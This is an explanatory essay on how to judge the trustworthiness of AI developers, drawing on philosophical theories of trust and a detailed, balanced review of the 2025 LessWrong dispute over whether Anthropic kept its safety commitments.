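# Judging whether AI developers can be trusted: why the public debate lacks common standards, and the attempts to supply them

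## What it means to trust a company that builds AI

AI developers are companies that train and release advanced AI models. The best known include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Llama) and xAI (Grok). These companies test their own models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and they largely decide for themselves what to do about the results. Outsiders see only part of that work, so arguments about the risks of AI often turn into arguments about whether the companies deserve trust.

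Many kinds of people take part in the debate. Current and former employees know things that outsiders don't, but often can't repeat them. Safety researchers at universities, nonprofits and the developers themselves study how to keep AI models from causing serious harm. Regulators write and enforce rules, and the public mostly hears about the disputes through the news. Much of the detailed argument happens on internet forums such as LessWrong, where writers have quarrelled since 2025 over whether Anthropic deserves any trust. In one thread, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a writer cites private conversations with Anthropic employees to dispute what the company had promised. Readers without such contacts can't check that kind of evidence.

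A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will find, measure and limit severe risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve of them. A typical framework names a dangerous capability, commits the company to test for it, and lists the safeguards that must be in place if a model has it. These safeguards include blocking certain requests and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025. California law now requires large developers to have one. Companies also revise their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's since September 2023, and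 the latest, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July 2026.

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a particular model to report test results and describe the safeguards it applied. It provides some of the evidence about whether the company kept the promises in its framework.

### Trusting a company to do something

The statement "I trust the company" is incomplete because it doesn't say what the company is trusted with or trusted to do. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), analysed trust as a three-part relation: A trusts B with some valued thing C. The management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman made much the same point in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), writing that anyone who asks "Do you trust them?" has to add "trust them to do what?" For companies, the most useful form is "A trusts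 B to do X."

What it means to trust Anthropic depends on what the company is trusted to do. A user who trusts it to keep conversations private depends mainly on competent security and on the company's restraint in using the data. The company has commercial reasons to behave well here, since a leak would drive customers away.

Suppose X is reporting a dangerous test result. The company learns the result first and may be the only party that ever does. The user depends on the company to disclose it, even though publishing it could delay a release. An outsider who finds nothing alarming in the system card can't tell whether the tests found nothing alarming or the company left something out. Researchers have tried to close this gap by making companies' claims checkable from outside.

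Finally, X could be stopping training if a danger appears. This is the most costly of the three, and a company has to do it only if the danger appears, so there may be no track record to judge it by. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that Anthropic's framework used to require it to pause or delay training more advanced models if their abilities outran its safety controls, and that the company removed this clause in February 2026, citing stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation.

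Someone who had trusted Anthropic to stop training therefore had to reconsider that month. The change did not directly affect people who had trusted it only with private conversations, but they might still have taken it as a sign of how the company treats its promises in general. Much of the disagreement about AI companies is over whether that inference is fair. Mayer and colleagues give a partial answer. They hold that a judgement of someone's ability may not carry over to a dissimilar task, but they treat a match between words and actions as evidence of integrity, which bears on other tasks too.

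It also matters whether the company ever agreed to do what it is trusted to do. Baier thought it plausible that trust is proper only if the trusted party has had some chance to accept or refuse it. METR found that eight of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting a model's development. Amazon's and xAI's were not among the eight, although both set conditions for holding back a release. Anyone who trusted either company in December 2025 to halt a model's development was therefore relying on a commitment that its framework did not contain.

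Baier added that trusting someone usually means giving them some discretion, within limits. In her example, a babysitter decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. The babysitter means well but has acted in an untrustworthy way for a babysitter. AI developers have a great deal of this kind of discretion because, under most frameworks, someone who works for the company decides whether an ambiguous test result counts as dangerous.

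### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

People rely on plenty of things they don't trust. In another of Baier's examples, Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, much less betrayed them. For Baier, trusting someone means relying on their good will. A shopper may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves, but trusts the shopkeeper only if they also count on the shopkeeper not wanting customers to be harmed.

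By that test, much of what people call trust in AI companies is only reliance. A law firm that sends documents to OpenAI may be counting on the contract and the threat of a lawsuit, and it needs no opinion about OpenAI's good will. Mayer and colleagues similarly argue that people can cooperate without trust where some outside control would punish bad behaviour. So it is consistent to use a company's products every day, distrust the company, and want laws that make it safe to rely on.

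Baier was writing about persons, and it is not obvious what good will means in a company whose managers, investors and staff may want different things. Mayer and colleagues offer a less demanding definition that is easier to apply to companies. They treat trust as an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions based on the expectation that the party will do something important to the one who trusts, whether or not anyone can monitor it.

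A party is trustworthy if it merits being relied on for the task in question. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, complains that public debate focuses on trust, which is an attitude, and neglects trustworthiness. She cites a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. These figures measure attitudes towards a type of professional and are not evidence of whether a particular doctor or journalist is honest. Someone with a low opinion of bank managers may still have good grounds for trusting one of them. Likewise, a poll finding that most people distrust AI companies is not evidence of whether a particular company is trustworthy.

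Measuring trustworthiness is much harder. O'Neill thinks the difficulty is fundamental, because the untrustworthy have to hide their untrustworthiness to fool anyone. A single act, good or bad, also doesn't establish what an institution is generally like. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill concludes that "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." Savers who gave their money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted him too much. She proposes that we aim to place trust well and refuse it well, by asking whether people are competent, honest and reliable in particular respects.

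### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues offer the best-known breakdown of what makes a party seem trustworthy. They reviewed earlier research, in which scholars had listed from one to ten factors, and reduced these to three.

**Ability** is the set of skills that lets a party do what it is trusted to do. It is specific to a domain, so a brilliant analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. For an AI developer, one relevant ability is telling whether its own model is dangerous, because a company that sincerely intends to report a dangerous model may not know that it has one. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of its framework, admitted to having trouble with this. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high.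 Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, and the results remained ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish.

**Benevolence** is the extent to which the trusted party wants to do good to the one who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in *Trust Issues in AI* (2024) that corporate models exist to enrich their owners and that any benefit to users is incidental. They point to Meta, which gave its Llama models away while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged that the company would eventually make money from them through fees and advertising. But a person can want profits and also want customers to come to no harm, as Baier's example of the shopkeeper suggests. Although the profit motive doesn't show that benevolence is absent, it makes it hard to detect, because a company that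 cared about its users and one that only wanted their money would often act alike until users' interests conflicted with profit.

**Integrity** is the trusting party's perception that the other keeps to principles the trusting party finds acceptable. Anthropic's abandoned commitment to pause is the obvious example. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version abandons many earlier commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic says in its announcement that it always intended to revise the framework over time, and that a company acting alone might find it impossible to put in place some of the safeguards Anthropic had envisaged for more capable models.

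The 1995 model shows where the two sides disagree. Mayer and colleagues describe a manager whose decision looks inconsistent with earlier ones. Employees question the manager's integrity until they learn that the order came from above, which makes the decision seem unavoidable. Anthropic's appeal to competition has the same structure. It persuades only people who agree that competition left the company no choice, and the critics don't agree. The two sides also differ over principles. Someone who thinks a developer should never pause alone while its rivals carry on will find the new policy acceptable, and may even prefer it, while someone who thinks a promise about catastrophic risk should hold whatever rivals do will see the policy as a failure of integrity.

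The three factors can vary independently, and each is a matter of degree, so Mayer and colleagues treat trustworthiness as a continuum. They also separate trust from the decision to act on it. In their model, a person takes a risk only if their trust exceeds the risk they perceive. Two people may therefore think equally well of OpenAI, yet only one will depend on it because the other believes that advanced AI could kill a great many people. People often mistake this kind of disagreement about the stakes for a disagreement about the company.

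The model has limits when applied to a company, because it was designed for one individual trusting another inside an organisation and explicitly leaves out trust in larger social systems. *Trust in Institutions and Governance* (2020), a handbook chapter, warns that mechanisms which sustain trust between two people or in a small community are often unavailable when the trusted party is an institution. Hardly anyone outside an AI company can watch it the way an employee can watch a manager over several years.

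### Trustworthy models and trustworthy companies

In government documents and technical research, "trustworthy AI" usually refers to the AI systems themselves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose definitions many others borrow, says a trustworthy system should be safe, secure and resilient, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, fair, accountable and transparent, and valid and reliable. Many philosophers would call most of this reliability rather than trustworthiness. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* notes, they deny that people trust the chairs they sit on.

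Judging a company is different from judging its model. A developer might release a dependable model while concealing an embarrassing test result, or be scrupulous and still release a model that turns out to be unsafe. But the two judgements are connected. Schneier and Sanders argue that a model's origin matters a great deal, because a handful of companies decide in private what data to train models on and which questions the models may answer. Users who can't inspect those choices have to rely on their judgement of the company.

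People use the vocabulary of trust inconsistently even when describing AI systems. In *Trust Issues*, Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco (2024) compared how governments and researchers use it. They noted which terms appeared in ten national policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. For the research literature, they used a classifier to find AI papers in a database of about 184 million publications, then searched titles and abstracts from 2010 to 2021 for words based on NIST's list, which left 322,209 papers. They then reviewed by hand the 50 most cited papers from 2021 for each of thirteen terms, 650 in all.

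Six concepts appeared consistently across the policy documents: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. The five countries did not always mean the same thing by them. Four tied fairness to preventing discrimination, while Canada drew on its legal idea of procedural fairness, which includes an impartial decision-maker and a right to hear the reasons for a decision.

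The research papers had a different emphasis. In 2021, reliability appeared in 14,812 of them and accountability in only 276. Transparency, fairness and explainability were also among the rarest terms. But the raw counts exaggerate how much attention researchers gave to reliable AI, because about a third of the reliability papers reviewed by hand were about using AI to make something else reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine. Similarly, in nearly two-thirds of the papers that used "bias", the word referred to a technical component of an algorithm, not discrimination.

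Toney-Wails and colleagues judged these differences real but bridgeable. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre behind the work, was more worried in a commentary on the policy documents, warning that the differing definitions could hinder technology sharing between countries. The frequency gap seems more important for judging companies. Accountability is the concept on the list that most directly concerns people, since the governments used it to mean that humans must answer for the harm an AI system does. It was also the rarest in the research, and most of the papers that mentioned it didn't propose a way to achieve it.

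## The 2025 dispute over whether Anthropic is untrustworthy

On 28 November 2025 Mikhail Samin, who works on AI governance and runs two small nonprofits, published "Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy" on LessWrong. The dispute is unusually well documented because Samin quoted the company's letters and public statements at length, and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI replied in the comments.

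Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 and presented it as the developer that would put safety first. Samin argues that its leaders misled employees, investors and the public about this, and that Anthropic now resembles any other leading developer trying to win a race. He accuses them of breaking private promises not to push the frontier of AI capabilities, making departing staff sign secret agreements, lobbying against the kind of regulation they had asked for, and quietly dropping commitments from the company's safety framework.

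The condition in the title refers to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors and is meant to hold the company to its mission. Samin suspects that those directors could not dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but he can't be sure because that depends on an investors' agreement that Anthropic has not published. He wants governance that would let people rely on the company even if its leaders were not trustworthy.

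The post has a narrower purpose than its title suggests. Samin asks people applying for non-safety jobs at Anthropic to consider whether its leaders deserve their trust. He asks current staff to seriously consider stopping work on more capable models, or else to press for stronger governance. He also suggests that they write down in advance what evidence would make them leave. Deciding whether to work for the company calls for different evidence from deciding whether to share data with it.

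### Five charges

To judge a company's character from an event, a critic needs a standard the company should have met, evidence of what it did, and an inference connecting the two. Samin's charges vary considerably in how well they meet these requirements.

The complaint about severance agreements is the best supported. Anthropic had asked some departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Samin assumes that a company inviting scrutiny of its safety work shouldn't buy the silence of the people who know it best. Anthropic came to accept much the same standard. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that routine use of such agreements conflicted with the company's mission and that it would not enforce them against anyone with safety concerns.

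The leaders' honesty about the agreements is still disputed. OpenAI's similar agreements came to light in May 2024, but Anthropic did not address its own until July, when Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, revealed them. Samin infers that Anthropic acted only because the agreements had been exposed. McCandlish said the company had recently been removing the terms from its standard agreements. He also wrote that some of the old agreements had been "unclear" about whether signatories could mention them, which Habryka called a lie. Neel Nanda, who had signed one, confirmed that his agreement explicitly forbade him to discuss its existence. "Unclear" was therefore wrong for at least that agreement, though Nanda's testimony can't show whether McCandlish knew that.

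A second charge concerns the RAISE Act, a New York bill to regulate the developers of the most advanced models. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, wrote that the bill might impose multi-million dollar fines for minor violations, which he called "a real risk to smaller companies". Alex Bores, the legislator who wrote the bill, replied that it covered only companies spending more than $100 million on computing power for their final training runs, and that courts usually keep the largest fines for severe violations.

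Few people would reject the standard that a company shouldn't mislead the public about a bill, and anyone can look up the threshold. Samin goes further and says that Clark lied, arguing that Clark "would have known this". That is plausible, since a head of policy ought to know whom a bill covers, but it is still a guess about what Clark had in mind. A company can spend $100 million on computing power and be far smaller than Google. If Clark meant companies like that, the remark was misleading but not plainly false.

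The charge about the frontier is harder to judge because it depends on whether a remark counts as a promise. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, believed after talking with Amodei that Anthropic had committed not to advance the frontier. Samin says that Nishad Singh, another early investor and a former executive of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, came away from a conversation with Amodei believing the same. The writer Gwern Branwen talked with Amodei in October 2022 and understood that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said the model beat its peers on most common tests.

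Nobody disputes the release. Some Anthropic employees told Ray Arnold, who writes on LessWrong as Raemon, that staying behind the frontier had been a priority for a time but "never an explicit commitment". The possible explanations Arnold listed included listeners reading too much into Amodei's words, poor communication by Amodei, an honest change of mind, deliberate vagueness and outright lying. He thought even poor communication was serious in someone raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology.

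Samin withdrew one piece of evidence for this charge, a quotation from an Anthropic employee about staying near the front of the pack but not at the very front. A reader had pointed out that the words were Arnold's recollection of a private conversation, and Samin deleted them and apologised. Moskovitz, Singh and Branwen had similar impressions, so it is still unlikely that the charge rests on one listener's mishearing, but their impressions don't establish what Amodei said. Samin also argues that if Anthropic's policy changed, the company should have said so. That standard doesn't depend on the exact words, and Anthropic could have failed to meet it without ever having made a promise.

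The most complicated charge concerns SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols, review them every year and comply with them. In 2023 Amodei had told the US Senate that the law should require testing and auditing during training. Samin assumes that someone who asks for such a law should support one when it is proposed. Anthropic instead asked California's legislators to remove the provisions allowing enforcement before harm had occurred, the plan for a new state agency and the protections for whistleblowers. It argued that safety practice was still being researched and was too unsettled for the state to prescribe. By Samin's count, the final bill met five of Anthropic's requests in full and three in part, and rejected one. Anthropic then sent the governor a letter that credited the bill with some benefits but did not formally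 support it.

Samin infers that Anthropic tried to kill the bill, pointing to amendments that touched the remit of every committee in the legislature and would have given each of them another chance to block it. A spokesperson for Anthropic said the company wanted to "refocus the bill on frontier AI safety". In the comments, one defender called Samin's claim that Anthropic lobbied hard to weaken the bill "complicated", because the company was moving it from a strong version that could not become law to a weaker one that might. The defender said it was false that Anthropic tried to kill the bill, and false that only pressure from staff made it behave better than its rivals.

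A sceptic asked how Anthropic's leaders could have been so sure that the strong version of the bill would fail, and whether a major developer's open support would have improved its chances. The defender answered that politics at this level takes expertise and a lot of context. That may be right, but an outsider can't check it. The governor vetoed the amended bill, which fits both accounts. Anthropic's letters show that it asked for weaker enforcement. Whether this was a betrayal depends on whether its leaders owed their support to any law that required testing or only to the strongest law they thought could pass.

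The weakest of the five claims is that Anthropic is now "basically just as focused on commercializing its products" as OpenAI. Samin does name a comparison here, and it is a fair one, since Anthropic's founders reportedly left OpenAI partly over its commercial turn. However, he gives no measure of commercial focus. Both companies sell products, but they might differ greatly in how many people work on those products or how much computing power goes to safety research.

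### A drift in one direction

Samin bases his verdict on a pattern rather than any single charge. He argues that Anthropic's leaders always have a reasonable-sounding explanation for changing position, but that the changes consistently make the company less cautious. If the leaders were only learning about the world, he would expect something closer to a random walk, with some changes making the company more cautious.

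Some invented numbers show how strong this argument could be. Suppose that leaders who are honestly learning are equally likely to become more or less cautious each time they change position, while leaders giving in to commercial pressure become less cautious nine times out of ten. Five changes in a row towards less caution would have a probability of about 3% if the leaders were honestly learning and about 59% if they were giving in, which is about nineteen times as likely.

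That calculation assumes the five changes are independent. An OpenAI employee commented that changes in the landscape had led the leaders of all AI companies to revise their views. If a single discovery caused all five changes, such as rivals catching up faster than expected, they would count as roughly one change and the ratio would fall from nineteen to 1.8. Samin could fairly answer that competition from rivals is the pressure he has in mind.

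Selection is also a problem, because Samin set out to document misconduct, and a list made for that purpose will lean one way whatever the leaders' motives are. To test his argument properly, someone would have to collect all of Anthropic's changes of position, including any that made it more cautious, and see how lopsided the full list was.

### The demand for a stated standard

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, wrote the most prominent criticism of the post. He agreed that there was evidence of "various shady things" and that someone should collect it in one place. But he called "Anthropic is untrustworthy" an "extremely low-resolution claim". He argued that a critic who wanted to help readers understand the company would explain what "untrustworthy" meant by comparing it with other AI developers, companies in general, people in general, or some other standard that readers could accept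 or reject. He advised people to treat the post as a collection of links and mostly ignore the story connecting them.

Samin replied that a conclusion doesn't always need nuance to be true, and that "untrustworthy" may accurately describe a system as a whole even if it has many parts. Ngo compared this to calling a person unreliable. Everyone is unreliable to some degree, so calling someone unreliable assumes an unstated cut-off.

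Samin has a point about simple verdicts. If a bank has stolen from its customers, "don't trust it with your money" is complete advice, because it names the task and the cut-off is obvious. One commenter asked a similar question about Anthropic: should people assume that the company will keep its commitments when it has incentives to break them? A plain "no" would be clear and useful. But the post's title doesn't mention commitments, and the charges cover several different matters. Misdescribing a contract affects whether people should believe the company's statements, while being commercial does not by itself.

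Samin asked Ngo for an example of a passage where readers couldn't tell evidence from inference, and Ngo sent six. They included the sentence about commercial focus, the remark about what Clark would have known, and a claim that a need to look good internally "fully explained" Anthropic's relatively good conduct. All three go beyond the evidence Samin gave for them. But Ngo's earlier claim that the whole post made evidence and inference hard to separate is overstated, because Samin labels some claims as speculative. One of these is that Anthropic backed US export controls partly to keep Saudi investment away from OpenAI, which he says he could not confirm with several independent sources. Ngo's complaint also doesn't weaken the charge about severance agreements.

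Samin does compare Anthropic with others, but he keeps changing the comparison. He says that other leading developers are "even worse", which makes Anthropic the best of them. He also says that Anthropic did much worse on SB 1047 than an idealised Anthropic that truly cared about safety would have done. Throughout the post, he also measures the company against its own earlier statements. A reader could accept all three judgements and still not know which one the title refers to.

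None of the available comparisons is neutral. *Anthropic Is Not Your Friend*, a blog essay, rejects judging Anthropic against rival developers. It imagines about four companies building portals through which superior beings could enter our world, and asks why anyone would judge one of them by how reasonable the four are on average. The OpenAI employee instead complained that many critics of both companies have "unrealistic and naive world views". Another commenter replied by pointing to financial auditing and safety-critical industries, where a firm that breaks trust can quickly go bankrupt. This commenter admitted that AI companies face no such pressure and called the standard unrealistic for now, but wanted the industry to move towards it. Auditing at least shows that a business can meet the standard.

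Some defenders changed the standard in another way, by arguing that Anthropic does more good than harm. An employee on Anthropic's alignment team, which works on making models behave as intended, wrote that most people they talk to think the situation would be worse if the company didn't exist. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the charity evaluator GiveWell and now works at Anthropic, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin that the company was racing to win while still prioritising safety.

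Even if they are right, this doesn't answer the charge, because a company could mislead its investors and still leave the world better off. On the frontier promise, one commenter thought it was probably good that Anthropic had advanced the frontier, but that its leaders had been either dishonest or negligently bad at predicting their own behaviour. Both judgements matter to an applicant, who might decide to join a company that does good and still not believe what its leaders say.

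### Whether a company is the kind of thing one can trust

The same commenter doubted Samin's framing of the dispute. He wrote that it is "sort of a type error" to speak of trusting Anthropic at all. In programming, a type error means applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing, such as dividing a word by a number. Anthropic is made up of executives, employees, directors, trustees and investors, who influence different decisions. He suspected that people talk about trusting the company mainly when deciding whether to make it more powerful, for example by working on its models.

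He thought most Anthropic staff took their leaders at their word too readily, and that the company's statements were a poor guide to what it would do. His other worry would apply even if the company were honest, since an honest company with mistaken beliefs can be just as dangerous to depend on. The leaders were much less concerned than he was that AI systems might be badly misaligned, meaning that they would pursue goals their makers never intended. If the evidence on that were ambiguous, he expected the leaders to go ahead with more powerful models where he would stop.

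A respondent agreed that anyone trying to predict what a company will do should look at the factions and people inside it, but argued that the company still makes decisions, and that others either can or can't rely on it to do what it says. Even if every person in charge were trustworthy, the respondent added, the company might still break its word because of how it combines their decisions. The commenter who had raised the type error answered that he didn't really disagree, except about how Samin had interpreted the evidence.

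The reply seems right, since people can rely on a company even if Baier's notion of good will doesn't apply to it. But the objection still somewhat weakens Samin's broader argument. A lobbying decision by the policy team may be poor evidence of how the people who test models for dangerous abilities will behave, unless the same leaders control both.

Another commenter questioned whether Anthropic's leaders had to be either honest or part of a conspiracy. Anthropic employs many people who had left OpenAI in protest, so a coordinated deception would be hard to sustain. The commenter thought it more plausible that well-meaning leaders held biased beliefs, unknowingly reported events selectively, or let things slip as people in large organisations do. Samin replied that this list was closer to his own view than the deliberate deception someone else had attributed to him. He and some of his critics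 therefore disagreed less about motives than his title implied, though an applicant who relies on a promise can be harmed as much by leaders who deceive themselves as by leaders who lie.

### Private evidence and declared interests

Much of the remaining disagreement depended on information most readers could not see. The employee on Anthropic's alignment team said they had a lot of non-public information that pointed to very different conclusions from Samin's citations, and that several of those citations came from people who had lied about the company before. The employee gave no details. They also said they had written down the conditions under which they would resign in protest. A reader objected that anyone who makes such comments without evidence or arguments to evaluate is mostly asking people to defer to their judgement.

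Samin relies on private evidence too. Citing unnamed sources, he reports that in December 2024 Clark tried to persuade Congressman Jay Obernolte to support a federal law overriding state AI laws. A commenter pointed out that readers can't assess this without knowing what was said. Obernolte might already have been planning such a law, in which case Clark could simply have been discussing it with him. Samin asked people to send corrections, privately if necessary, and promised not to share their information without permission. This might make his post more accurate, but it would not let outsiders check it.

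When readers have to take someone's word, it matters what that person stands to gain. The alignment employee works for the company under discussion. Samin said he hoped the post would reduce trust in Clark and Amodei. Ngo disclosed that about two-thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares, and that he was a friend of Habryka and had recently donated to Habryka's organisation. An investor in OpenAI might be expected to welcome damage to Anthropic's reputation, but Ngo partly defended the company. However, a higher bar for accusations would also protect OpenAI. These interests don't affect the spending threshold in the RAISE Act, which readers can look up themselves.

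### Who pays for precise criticism

Ngo conceded that his standard puts more stress on critics, who must justify each claim. He sympathised with Samin's frustration at people who trust Anthropic naively, and thought the AI safety community had made that mistake more often than the opposite one. But he also felt that outsiders underestimate how much the head of an AI company has to manage, and how easily a broadly trustworthy person can fail to keep up with some of it. He said he didn't know how to balance the two.

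The burden of providing evidence falls mostly on people outside the company. To test the claim about commercial focus in the way Ngo suggests, Samin would need figures for Anthropic's staffing and computing use, which Anthropic has but need not publish. If critics must produce that kind of evidence before anyone listens, companies benefit from secrecy. Employees could supply some of the missing information, but they would take a risk by doing so, and Samin left out some of what he had learned because it might have identified a source.

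Vague criticism also does harm, mostly to people other than the critic. Leaders can't rebut a charge without knowing which standard they allegedly broke, and readers can't tell a serious breach from a trivial one. Ngo feared that posts like Samin's create a "miasma of distrust" without establishing that the company broke any clear and desirable rule. People may then ignore later critics who have better evidence.

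In a related exchange about the frontier promise, one commenter argued that companies building a technology that might end humanity owe the world firm commitments and a much higher standard of explanation. Someone replied that Anthropic presumably thinks its own inaction could also lead to disaster, so it could demand the same standard from anyone trying to slow it down. These demands are less symmetrical than they look, because Anthropic can usually explain its own decisions with little effort, while a critic has to reconstruct them from outside. It would be reasonable to ask critics to state their standard and describe the evidence honestly, and to ask the company for the facts that only it has.

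The work of supporting a criticism also depends on how much the critic claims. Ngo said he holds posts to a higher standard than comments, and strong headlines to a higher standard than weak ones. Samin considered his own title the restrained option, since an experienced blogger had suggested "A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing". A post claiming only that Anthropic hid its severance terms and later misdescribed at least one agreement would have needed little evidence beyond McCandlish's statement and Nanda's reply. But an applicant reading it would have had to work out alone what those facts implied about the rest of the company.

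## Why the argument splits into two camps

Most people who look closely at an AI developer form a mixed opinion of it, but in public they tend to either defend or criticize it. This split has several causes, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Decisions that allow only yes or no

An applicant who is only 60% confident that Anthropic deserves trust still has to accept or decline a job there. Similarly, an investor has to buy or not buy, and a legislator has to vote for or against a bill. If decisions like these cause polarisation, people's choices should look more extreme than the reasons they give.

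The choice made by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith fits that prediction. He worked for almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, and left in late 2025 to help Anthropic design Claude's character. He wrote at the time that he expected the company to do more good than harm, but that he was less sure of this than he would like and wasn't certain that taking the job was right. An outsider who knows only that he took the job can't see these doubts. Carlsmith published a long account of them, partly because he worried that his move would signal more approval than he felt.

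People can make a yes-or-no decision about an AI company without reaching a yes-or-no judgement of it. Carlsmith thought he might be right to work at Anthropic even if the company as a whole did harm, as long as his own work did good. Much of the simplification into a yes-or-no judgement happens when other people interpret the decision. One investor in AI companies reports often hearing that anyone worried about AI shouldn't put money into it. *Anthropic Is Not Your Friend* describes a similar habit in people who have no decision to make, who think of the company as a friend or an enemy because they are used to thinking of other people that way. These are participants' impressions, not measurements, so they show that the simplification happens but not how much of the split it explains.

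### Disagreement about the danger

People who agree about what a company did may still judge it differently if they disagree about how dangerous AI is. One example is the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic applied it to language models, and it helped turn those models into chatbots people wanted to use.

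In his 80,000 Hours interview with Robert Wiblin, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky says some people count the spread of RLHF as a success for safety, while others think its popularity shows that it was a commercial invention all along. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, takes the harsher view in his 2026 essay *What just happened?*. He sees little difference between this work and what a far-sighted person would have done to make AI as capable as possible. People who think faster progress is mostly harmless would barely consider that a criticism, but for people who think it could kill everyone, it is one of the most serious criticisms one could make of a safety researcher.

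How dangerous people think AI is seems to affect their trust in developers most in combination with whether they think a cautious company can reduce the danger by taking part. Carlsmith puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at more than 10%, and thinks Anthropic itself could play an important part in that. He went to work there anyway, because he thought it might be the best way for him to help the arrival of advanced AI go well. Many of the company's fiercest critics share his fear but think that working for a leading developer makes the danger worse.

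### Conduct or incentives

Some people judge a developer by what it has done, and others by what its owners and staff stand to gain. Two people who use different methods can look at the same facts and rank the companies in opposite orders.

*Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) launched a website that rated developers on their safety practices and put OpenAI and Anthropic at the top, as the least bad of the group. Soon after, a commenter called Linch asked how much weight to give to whether companies were doing "kind of reasonable" things, as opposed to what their incentives were. Linch thought OpenAI's and Anthropic's incentives put them in a really bad position. A developer inside a large technology company has other sources of revenue. Google DeepMind's employees, for instance, hold shares in Alphabet, so most of the variation in their earnings would not come from AI, at least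 in the short term.

Judging by conduct also depends on what outsiders can see. In the same thread, a commenter, Dan H, argued that Google protected its secrets better than OpenAI or Anthropic because it had far more experience. Stein-Perlman had the same impression but couldn't find objective criteria, based on public information, that would capture it. Dan H gave the example that Google reliably used physical security keys and others did not, but admitted that it was unclear what a good checklist would contain.

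Incentives are most useful for predicting acts that a company has not yet had to perform. A developer's good behaviour when it required little sacrifice is weak evidence of what it would do if stopping cost it billions of dollars. Even Carlsmith is wary of any hope that relies on Anthropic severely damaging its own business.

But looking at incentives doesn't help distinguish between companies in nearly the same position, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It can also mislead, since belonging to Google did not keep DeepMind out of the race for long. Ngo recalls that DeepMind gave OpenAI's early language models relatively little attention, because its leaders believed that AI would need to learn in something like a physical world. Then Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI and urged his new colleagues to catch up, and in 2020 he helped start work on DeepMind's first large language model.

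### Who speaks and who stays quiet

Safety researchers often need access to the most capable models, and developers sometimes give outside groups that access before release. According to *Anthropic Is Not Your Friend*, many people in the field deliberately criticise developers less to stay on good terms with them. Its evidence is that many of them have said so in private. If that is right, expert opinion looks more favourable in public than it is, and a researcher's silence doesn't necessarily mean approval.

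Readers make the same mistake with praise. The essayist sometimes praises Anthropic for a particular act and finds that people then assume general support for the company, partly because Anthropic employees cite such remarks as evidence that their company is good. Critics who give deserved credit may therefore help the side they disagree with, which gives them a reason to stop. If they do, critics look more uniformly hostile than they are.

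Employees are under more pressure. Many at Anthropic have shares worth millions of dollars, and many have made close friends there. The essayist thinks such people would find it very hard to believe they and their friends were making the world worse, even if it were true.

In a public exchange about his pay, a reader asked Carlsmith why someone with influence over safety would accept shares in Anthropic. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, since a decision in favour of safety could cost shareholders a great deal. He accepted the shares for the time being, citing his family, his freedom to change jobs and the good he could do by donating money. He had also agreed with Anthropic in advance that he could write publicly without its approval, except about his own work there.

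Another Anthropic employee said that their shares hardly affected their judgement. They thought they were much more biased by their social surroundings, their secure and prestigious job, and the appeal of having inside knowledge. Someone replied, correctly, that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee's account should still worry outsiders, because a company can publish who owns its shares and an employee can give shares away, but neither is possible with friendships.

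*Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* traces links between Anthropic's leaders and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of the money for AI safety. Some of these links are old friendships. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, once shared a house with her brother Dario, the chief executive. Such ties mean that a reader who counts how many thoughtful people vouch for the company is counting people who influence one another, though the ties don't make anyone's arguments wrong.

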